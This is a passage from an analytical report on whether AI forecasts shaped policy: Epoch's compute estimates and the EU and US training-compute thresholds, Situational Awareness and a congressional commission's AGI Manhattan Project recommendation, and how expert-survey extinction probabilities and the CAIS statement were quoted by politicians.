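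| Publication | What it cites | What the citation supports | Link between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish report | Expert survey with a median of 2040 | When human-level AI might arrive | A co-author of the survey directed one of the groups that produced the report |
| European Commission | Epoch's 2024 study of training costs | What it costs to train a model large enough for the strictest rules | Epoch advised the Commission's research centre in 2023 |
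| Erben and colleagues | Epoch's data on training runs | Advice to change an EU threshold | Epoch's director is a co-author |

Three documents are too few to show how common each use is. But only the Finnish document cites a timeline forecast, and in all three cases the people who did the cited work had dealings with the institution that published the citation. The Overton database classifies documents by where it collected them, which Murat and colleagues list as a limitation because the source is not always the author. Overton could therefore count the study by Erben and colleagues, the last of the three, as an EU document that cites Epoch, although Epoch's director helped write it and its editors state that it does not represent the Commission's position.

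### The claim about compute thresholds

People sometimes base a much larger claim on a citation. *Powerful Predictions*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, looked for forecasts with real effects and found three official documents that referred to Epoch. One was the European Commission's questions and answers, and the post suggested that Epoch's research "may have informed" the threshold that decides which AI models face the EU's strictest rules. The American threshold uses the same unit, but that alone does not show that Epoch's research informed it.

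Both thresholds measure the computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as quoted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about such models and show how they had tested them, according to *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned.

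The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Neither the order's clause nor Article 51 cites a source for its number. This is normal for legal texts and is one reason citation counts show so little about them.

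Regulators who want to cover the largest models need to know how large those models are. Companies often keep this secret, so Epoch's estimates are relevant. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest model in its 2023 figures, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold is about half that, which covers GPT-4, and the American one is nearly five times as high, which exempts it. The same estimate is therefore compatible with either rule, and the choice between them depends on whether the regulator wants to supervise today's best models or only the next generation.

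Epoch's numbers circulated among people lobbying the EU's negotiators. In October 2023, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), written for the policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, urged the negotiators to define a class of "frontier" models by training computation. It cited Epoch's database and proposed a starting threshold of 10²⁴, which seven existing models exceeded. After the American order, Bas repeated the proposal in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, with a table of Epoch's estimates, and advised against fixing any number in the law because better algorithms would soon make it outdated.

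The number the negotiators put in the law was ten times higher. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv that their compromise text contained 10²⁵ by 7 December. Bas did get a threshold based on computation and a power to update it, but the lobbying paper that most clearly connects Epoch's data to the negotiations recommended a different number.

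The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted eight models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, two above 10²⁵ (one of them unconfirmed) and none above 10²⁶. Raising the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ mattered to companies because it cut the number of models covered from ten to two. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) cited these counts on 9 December, just after the deal, to argue that 10²⁵ was too high. Counting this critical citation as support for the threshold would reverse its meaning.

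The Commission's citation of Epoch prompted the blogger's suggestion but does not support it. The Commission cites a 2024 study for the claim that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. That study came out after the negotiators had settled on the threshold, so it cannot be why they chose it. The Commission's stated reason for the threshold is to capture the most advanced models.

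The Joint Research Centre, which has given scientific support to the Act's drafting since 2020, offers a more promising route. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* records consultations and collaborations with the centre that year. People close to the negotiations therefore probably knew Epoch's work, though the report does not show that the consultations concerned the threshold. According to the centre's editors, their internal study of the Act's rules on general-purpose models came after the December agreement.

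Epoch's report advertises a "direct impact on government policies" and invites donations, so Epoch had good reason to take credit for a famous number in a major law. Yet the report claims credit for neither threshold. Confidentiality might explain the omission, but the omission still makes it somewhat less likely that Epoch was the source of either one. Two years later, Epoch's director and his co-authors wrote only that 10²⁵ was "likely established" to capture the most advanced models of the time, which reads like an inference from the number rather than the recollection of someone who had proposed it.

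**Would the number have been different?** Even if an official did take GPT-4's size from Epoch, the official could have found it elsewhere. Erben and colleagues describe the usual calculation: multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of training and the share of peak speed actually achieved. OpenAI had published a method of this kind in 2018. A 2023 report by Patel and Wong said that GPT-4's training used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If training lasted three months (7.8 million seconds) and the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the total is:

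25,000 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million × ⅓ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

This is almost exactly Epoch's estimate. With a shorter training run or less efficient chips, the answer could fall slightly below 10²⁵, so Epoch's more careful work had some value, but a drafter who wanted a round number near GPT-4's training compute would probably still have chosen 10²⁵. Another possible source was the American order, which came out less than six weeks before the compromise text and had already made powers of ten the natural way to write such a rule.

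The policymakers who set the EU threshold probably saw Epoch's work, and lobbyists cited it. But the Commission did not give that work as its reason for the threshold, which it explained by referring to the most advanced models. Whether Epoch changed the decision remains unproven, and it is less likely because other sources gave the same estimate.

The evidence that Epoch influenced the American threshold is weaker. Epoch's list of its work with policymakers in 2023 includes British and European bodies but no American agency. Epoch studied the order only after its publication, when it searched for biological models above the limit of 10²³ and found one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), draws on Epoch's research to explain why governments might regulate computation, and several of them worked at OpenAI or at well-known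 policy institutes. The paper appeared in February 2024, more than three months too late to be part of the order's background, though a reader could easily assume it was.

In both cases, the law's influence on Epoch is easier to see than any influence in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds, partly to help regulators who use them. The first model that Epoch placed above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A search for documents that mention both Epoch and the thresholds would find this paper, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a cause of the rules when it was an effect.

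The EU's next decision is a fairer test of Epoch's influence because this time the projections came first. Erben and colleagues expected the number of models above 10²⁵ to grow so quickly that regulators might be unable to assess them all, though their estimates for 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The Commission's research centre had commissioned and published the study. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

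## Situational Awareness and the calls for an American AI Manhattan Project

A recommendation written in sentences gives a researcher much more to compare with a forecast than a law that contains only a number. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. Five months earlier, in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that the American government would eventually run a project of this kind. The two texts resemble each other mainly in the name they use for the project.

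### The prediction and the recommendation

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to pay little attention to AGI until AI systems become frightening, sometime in 2026 or 2027. Officials will then start asking whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project, and some version of one will exist by 2027 or 2028. He leaves its legal form open, but thinks the most likely arrangement is something like the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors. AI labs and cloud companies would work under government direction, Congress would pay for vast amounts of chips and power, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks a private start-up is the wrong place to build superintelligence.

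*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes the trigger Aschenbrenner has in mind. Shocking demonstrations, attacks or accidents alarm the security agencies, and proposals "from locking down the labs to outright nationalization" then reach the president. The government project was a selling point of the essay from the start. On 4 June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a four-and-a-half-hour interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), with a "trillion dollar nationalized cluster" first in its list of topics.

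The recommendation comes from *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000, and the congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members. The commission asked Congress to establish and fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, but did not specify a budget or deadline. It proposed two measures. The first would give the government authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Under the second, the secretary of defence would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

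The *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) makes 32 recommendations and lists the AGI programme first among the ten that the commission considers most important. All twelve members voted for the report, which was current to 11 October 2024, four months after the essay was published.

### Comparing the texts

A shared worry about China would be weak evidence that the commission drew on the essay. An odd definition, an unusual date or a mistake that appears in both texts would be much stronger evidence.

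| Feature | *Situational Awareness* | The commission's recommendation | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AGI Manhattan Project | "Manhattan Project-like program" | Yes, but the phrase is older than both |
| Meaning of AGI | Can do an AI researcher's work | Equals people in all cognitive domains and surpasses the best at every task | No |
| Date | AGI by about 2027, a government project by 2027 or 2028 | None | No |
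| Argument that AGI is near | Growth in computing power and better algorithms | None | No |
| Means | Partnership with the labs, huge spending, a secure site | Contracts with companies, priority for supplies | Partly |
| Main dangers | Chinese theft, a Chinese lead, loss of control | A Chinese lead | Partly |

The commission's definition of AGI is muddled. It describes a system that is "as good as" people but also surpasses the sharpest of them. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out this inconsistency in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), adding that it would leave Congress unable to tell when the programme had succeeded. Surpassing the best minds at everything is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. The commission might have confused the two by reading his essay hastily, but it could also have picked up the confusion from AI executives.

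Even the exact wording of the commission's definition of AGI needs checking. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted the commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the published definition uses "surpass". The reporter may have misquoted it, or the commission may have corrected its own mistake. If the commission did write "usurp", that odd verb would be a better clue to where the definition came from than anything in the corrected version.

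The commission and the essay differ more in their evidence than in their wording. The commission's chapter describes Chinese chip subsidies, cloud computing, data exchanges and military purchases, but has no extrapolation like Aschenbrenner's to 2027. It finds that China is having "mixed success" in AI while the United States leads in most of what AI requires. It reports that industry insiders estimated Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and that the chairman of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, estimated the gap at two years or more.

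None of this is about a race to AGI. Lovely found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", as Anna Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* the day the report came out.

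The report also contains mistakes that a former OpenAI employee would not have made. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. In a reply to Lovely, a reader called Seth argued that people can grasp the importance of AGI without knowing such details. That is a fair defence of the recommendation, but the mistakes still indicate that whoever drafted the pages on AI was not working closely from *Situational Awareness*. They are weaker evidence about the source of the recommendation itself, which may have had a different author.

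The commissioners' recommendation also omits two main concerns that Aschenbrenner discusses at length, the danger that China will steal the labs' work and the technical problem of keeping superintelligence under control. A reader commenting under *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) searched the full report for "alignment", the usual term for the control problem, and found no use of it in that sense. Someone who took the project from the essay could have dropped these concerns deliberately, since they complicate the case for speed. But their absence leaves fewer features that might link the two texts.

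The recommendation has no endnotes. The chapter's first 87 endnotes, which run from Chinese industrial policy to the start of the discussion of AI chips, cite newspapers, think tanks, consultants and testimony, but not Aschenbrenner. The chapter also draws on a hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), at which Helberg gave an opening statement. The hearing took place on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay was published and while Aschenbrenner still worked at OpenAI, so the essay cannot have influenced the witnesses' testimony.

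### Who proposed it

The recommendation has no support in the chapter around it, so it must have come from somewhere else. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken said he had told his colleagues, "when I put this idea on the table", to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. Kuiken had previously been a national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

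Kuiken's other reasons were that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. He cited the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as examples of the government contracting with industry, and said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

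The commissioner who made the proposal gave these reasons himself, and in the published interview he credits neither Aschenbrenner nor any other forecaster. This is only weak evidence that the essay didn't influence him, because Axios condensed the conversation and did not ask where he got the idea, and a commissioner has little reason to volunteer that it came from a 165-page document posted online. His remark about where everyone is headed shows that he was responding to a general expectation about AGI. *Situational Awareness* had helped to spread that expectation, as had the companies trying to build AGI.

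In the interview, Axios asked whether the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek had increased the commissioners' sense of urgency. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, two months after the recommendation, so R1 may explain why people took up the proposal but not why the commission made it. Tong reported that OpenAI had published a blueprint for American AI strategy, which called for more government funding, a week before the commission's report. The report's text was already a month old by then, so the blueprint cannot explain the recommendation either.

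### The case for influence

The strongest argument that the essay influenced the commission is that something must have changed before the autumn, when AGI was at the top of the commission's list of recommendations. The commission had worried about China for more than twenty years without asking for an AGI programme, and the February hearing did not lead to a chapter about AGI. Its hawkishness was there all along, so it cannot explain the timing on its own. Fairfield and Charman used the same reasoning to rule out Chile's institutions as the cause of its tax reform.

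The essay was the most talked-about argument for a government AGI project in those months. Harris and Harris write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published. They were well placed to notice, having spent the previous year interviewing more than a hundred specialists and talking to dozens of congressional offices. But they also had a stake in the idea being important, since their own report explained how to carry it out. They mention the commission's recommendation in the same passage but do not claim that the essay led to it.

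Important people read Situational Awareness. Fortune reported that it circulated among national security officials, and Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, praised it on social media in September 2024, about two weeks before the commission finalized its text. Scott Aaronson told the magazine that he had expected "some general or national security person" to read it and decide that it required action.

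But most of these readers had no say in the recommendation. Donald Trump was a candidate at the time, and the commission answers to Congress. Helberg was the commissioner with the clearest links to Trump's circle. He was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and he later became an under secretary of state in Trump's administration. If the essay reached the commission through that circle, Helberg is the natural person to ask about it. No public record shows that he or Kuiken had the essay. Kuiken, who took credit for the proposal, came from the other party.

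It is also hard to separate the essay's influence from that of other events in 2024. AI companies released better models throughout the year, and their executives talked openly about AGI. Those developments alarmed Aschenbrenner too, and they could have led Kuiken to the same conclusion independently.

### An older comparison

The Manhattan Project had been a standard comparison for AI long before 2024. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

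This account of a private meeting, published years later, shows that the comparison was available in Washington seven years before the essay, but not that anyone on the commission heard the phrase from Altman. Altman's argument was the same one that Helberg made in 2024, that China is racing to AGI and so America must pay for its own effort. Aschenbrenner went further by proposing a project run by the government, which Altman is not reported to have done.

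A commission on national security also needs no special prompting to think of the atomic bomb. In its chapter, the commission cites Project 596, the Chinese programme that produced an atomic weapon in 1964, as an early example of China's national technology drives. Tong says the commission is known for hawkish proposals. If a commission with this outlook wanted to name the largest American technology programme it could, it would probably have chosen the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, and Kuiken mentioned both.

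Commercial interest is another possible explanation for the recommendation. It would direct contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, several of which had spent years warning officials about China. Transformer reports that Palantir secured defence contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive was saying that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Helberg's job with Palantir's chief executive makes it plausible that the idea came through a company. However, the prospect of contracts does not prove that the industry caused the proposal, just as Aschenbrenner's prediction of a project does not prove that he did. Kuiken is the only commissioner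 known to have claimed the idea, and he gave no sign of having got it from a company.

### How the race narrative developed

Much of the Transformer article comes from a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which examines how technology companies used the idea of an AI race with China. They trace American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank soon said the contest was at least as important as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was in trouble over its handling of personal data, warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

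In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released.

The study divides the AI race into two stages. Before ChatGPT, the race was mostly about industry, weapons and who would lead. Afterwards, three further beliefs spread among Washington's AI specialists: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these beliefs turned an open-ended contest into a race that someone could win, and the commission's recommendation makes sense only if someone can. In this history, *Situational Awareness*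 is one widely read statement of these beliefs among several. Another is an essay from the same year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead and credited the strategy to a draft from the research organisation RAND.

This history shows who used the race narrative and who gained from it, but not that officials would have decided differently without it. Another reason for caution is that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded some of the organisations in the story when it was called Open Philanthropy. The article discloses this.

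*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) lists academics who disputed the arms-race idea in 2019 and 2021. Scholars seldom debunk an idea that has no following, so their criticism is independent evidence that the idea was well established by then. Abiri writes about how companies and governments have used the race to argue against regulation, and he finds the same argument in China.

The obvious objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues is that two rival powers whose armed forces want AI will compete over it regardless of any lobbying or essay. China did have a national plan for AI. It had been running state technology programmes since at least the 1980s, and the commission cites an estimate that state-led investment in China's chip industry had exceeded $150 billion since 2014. This is a convincing explanation of why the commissioners worried about Chinese AI.

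Rivalry with China does not explain why the proposed programme aimed at AGI. China's plan was for industrial leadership, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China still does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American official who saw only the rivalry might have asked for more chips, more drones or faster adoption of AI by the armed forces. Somebody had to believe that AGI was both possible and decisive before asking for a programme to build it. That belief came from the AI community, and *Situational Awareness* was one of the ways it reached Washington.

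### From a phrase to a programme

The comparison became more popular after the commission used it. In early 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, began calling AI a second Manhattan Project, and in May his department said on social media that AI was "the next Manhattan Project". On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order describes as a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project.

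The order's use of the phrase "Manhattan Project" may not come from the essay by way of the commission, because the Department of Energy has its own reason to use it. The department grew out of the Manhattan Project and, according to the order, still runs laboratories that the project founded. With that history, it would probably compare any large scientific effort to the building of the bomb.

The Genesis Mission is also a different programme. The order directs the department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models for science on them, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. Its goal is faster discovery in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The commission wanted the government to acquire AGI itself, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the companies building AGI, but the order does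 neither of these things.

Some of Trump's officials rejected the premise. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. An administration can therefore adopt the Manhattan Project name and the rivalry with China without accepting the forecast that motivated the original proposal.

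Congress did even less. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still presenting the report to lawmakers, who were busy with the budget. The defence policy act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI. This shows that AGI had become a subject for legislation, but a committee to study AGI is much less than a funded race to build it. By late 2026 there was no sign that Congress had created the programme or that the Pentagon had issued the DX rating. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues cited the recommendation as evidence that a race narrative had taken hold in the United States.

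### Applying the tests

The standard tests of process tracing give the following results for the claim that *Situational Awareness* caused the commission's recommendation.

| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The essay came out before the commission finished its text | Passed, by four months |
| Hoop | The essay came out before Kuiken proposed the idea | Unknown, because he has given no date |
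| Straw in the wind | Both texts compare an AGI project to the Manhattan Project | Passed, but the comparison dates from at least 2017 |
| Straw in the wind | AGI is missing from the chapter's analysis but heads the recommendations | Passed, though new AI models could explain it too |
| Smoking gun | A commissioner, draft or endnote credits the essay | None found |
| Doubly decisive | Complete drafts show the proposal entering with the essay as its source | No such drafts are public |

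The textual evidence does little to settle whether the essay inspired the recommendation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the probability that it did starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the essay inspired the recommendation, the commissioners would very probably have mentioned the Manhattan Project (0.9), but they might well have done so anyway (0.6), a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The absence of Aschenbrenner's date, definition and security concerns is more likely without his influence (0.9) than with it (0.5), a ratio of 0.56. AGI's sudden appearance in the recommendations is perhaps twice as likely with his influence as without it. Together, these ratios raise the odds to 5 to 9, or 36%. All the figures are guesses, and a reader could reasonably move the answer ten points either way, but no sensible choice of figures would make the essay's influence nearly certain from these texts alone.

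The evidence shows that some officials and people around Trump were exposed to the essay, which is one of the four levels of influence, but it does not show this for the commissioners who pressed the idea. The recommendation does not cite the essay, and Kuiken's stated reasons do not mention it. The essay probably made a government AGI project easier to propose and easier for eleven colleagues to accept. There is no proof that the commission would have left out the recommendation without the essay, and the evidence slightly suggests it would have included it anyway. The United States did not get an AI Manhattan Project, so the claim that the essay produced one is wrong.

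Asking Kuiken when he first raised the idea could reveal more about where it came from than any further comparison of texts. If he raised it before June 2024, the published essay was not its source. If he raised it that summer, the next question is what he had been reading.

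## Expert-survey probabilities of AI catastrophe in political speech

A percentage is easier to trace through political speech than the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project, because it began as an answer to a particular question. Quotation tracing starts with that question. The researcher collects later uses of the number, orders them by date, and notes what each speaker left out of the original or added to it. Unusual wording can reveal which question a speaker was drawing on, even when the speaker names no source. The method also works for sentences. It can show that someone cited the number, but finding out whether the number changed anyone's decision takes other evidence.

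One of the most repeated statistics is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022.

### The questions and the answers

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 738 of them (17%) replied. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. Some 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

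"Extremely bad" could cover many outcomes, so AI Impacts also asked randomly chosen respondents one of two more specific questions. The first was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the first includes the second and so can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance. AI Impacts also suggests that a specific story can feel more likely than a general one.

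In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six and offered respondents $50. It reached 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15%. It also added a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* has the results for both years.

| Outcome | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
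| "Extremely bad" in the long run | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| The same, from any AI advance within 100 years | – | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

A survey can have a median of 5% even when about half of the respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 35 and 70%. The median is the sixth answer, 5%, but five of the eleven, or 45%, gave at least 10%, because nobody chose a number between 5 and 10. A few very high answers pull the mean up to 14%. These invented answers resemble the real ones from 2022, which a speaker could accurately summarize in several ways. "Nearly half see at least a 10% chance" is far more alarming than "the typical answer was 5%", and a speaker who wanted to reassure people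 could point out that a quarter said zero.

### From the questionnaire to Parliament

The 10% figure became famous through *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk by the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. They told their audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would "go extinct from our inability to control AI". They compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash.

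The phrase about inability to control AI shows that the claim came from the question that 162 people answered. Their median answer was 10%, so about half or more of them, some 80 people, gave at least that. The campaigners' arithmetic was therefore right, and in 2023, 51% of the 661 people who answered the same question also gave at least 10%. But the campaigners' sentence left out the response rate, the size of the subsample and the fact that the question also covered permanent loss of human power. A researcher who expected people to survive but permanently lose power to machines would have given a high probability, and in the talk that answer counted as a prediction of extinction.

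The most important omission is the part of the outcome other than extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. Some respondents' written comments suggest that the share may be low.

The television presenter Lester Holt stated the finding more carefully when he interviewed the pair. According to a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Video Link*, he said that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which matches the first question and its 48% result. Raskin then returned to the analogy of the plane and its engineers.

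Harris and Raskin gave the statistic as a reason for their warning, and one of them said it had surprised him. The survey therefore reaches the third level, a stated reason, in their case, though they also said that worried people in the AI industry had asked them to speak out.

Most of the press attention came well after the survey. AI Impacts published the results in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It lists ten notable citations of the survey, and the nine in news outlets all date from 2023. Five of the nine appeared in the New York Times. Another, by Samuel Hammond in Politico, called for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety" a year before *Situational Awareness* came out.

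Journalists also misreported the 2023 results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of widely varying answers as a joint finding. Its first sentence also applied the 5% to AI becoming uncontrollable, although the median for that question was 10%. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) came closer by reporting that a majority saw a risk of 5% or more, but it described the AI as superintelligence, which AI Impacts had not asked about.

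A speaker in a House of Lords debate made the same substitution. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, by the blogger lovkush, records the speaker citing the 2022 survey as finding that "a majority" gave at least a 10% chance to superintelligence causing something as bad as extinction. On the survey's general question the share was 48%, which is not a majority, and it fell to 38% in 2023, when almost five times as many people answered. The speaker used the survey to show that experts take the danger seriously, and nothing in the passage indicates that it was a reason for a decision.

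### Objections to the surveys

More than four-fifths of the researchers contacted did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. The paper attributes the difference from the AI Impacts survey partly to self-selection, but also to altered wording and two more years of AI progress.

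Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so worried people had little reason to sign up in greater numbers. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it very unlikely that activists produced the result, although people who answer surveys could still differ from their colleagues in other ways.

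Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, objected that the Center's claim rested on a response rate of 4%, which is roughly the 162 answers divided by the 4,271 people contacted. But AI Impacts chose at random which respondents would see the question, so the small number of answers makes the result less precise without biasing it. With 162 answers, the margin of error around a result of 50% is about eight percentage points.

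Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object to how the questions were framed and to funding from the effective altruism movement. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has no need to please anybody. Her answer addresses the charge of dishonesty, but not the milder possibility that funders and researchers who share a worry will choose to ask about it.

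Framing is the more serious problem. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave odds of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace, who collected the AI researchers' answers, doubts that they would shift so far. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right about the median, but she also says that the answers are rough estimates and that experts contradict themselves when the wording changes. Politicians who quote the answers as a measurement of the danger are therefore claiming more than she does.

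### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its many signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability or date, so it is a risk forecast only in the sense of a warning.

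The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, was the first to distort it. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk deserved a similar kind of priority. A danger much less likely than nuclear war could also deserve that priority if it were bad enough.

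According to press reports, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, asked the heads of AI labs why they had signed the statement. The timing is unclear, because Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. He may have known about it in advance or asked later, or somebody may have merged two memories. The official account of the meeting already lists "existential threats" among the subjects discussed, so the published statement can't have first brought the idea to Downing Street.

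The later links are easier to check, because the speeches and the summit's declaration are public.

| Date in 2023 | Event | What the text contains | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gives her annual address | The whole sentence, credited to AI developers, academics and experts | Citation |
| 26 October | Sunak gives a speech before the summit | The whole sentence, after a list of nearer dangers | Citation; the risk itself is one stated reason for the summit |
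| 1–2 November | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration at Bletchley Park | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with no mention of extinction or of the statement | None |

Von der Leyen used the statement to introduce a call for international rules and an expert panel on AI. The Commission had proposed its own AI law two years earlier, so the statement can't have prompted that law. Immediately after quoting the statement, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued that governments needed a shared understanding of such dangers, and building one was a purpose of the summit.

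The statement passes one hoop test as a cause of the summit, because Sunak announced the event on 7 June, eight days after the statement appeared. But eight days is a short time to conceive an international summit. Sunak had already been discussing the same fear with the labs, and GPT-4 had come out in March. The statement probably helped him justify a summit about extreme risks, but no public document shows that the summit depended on it.

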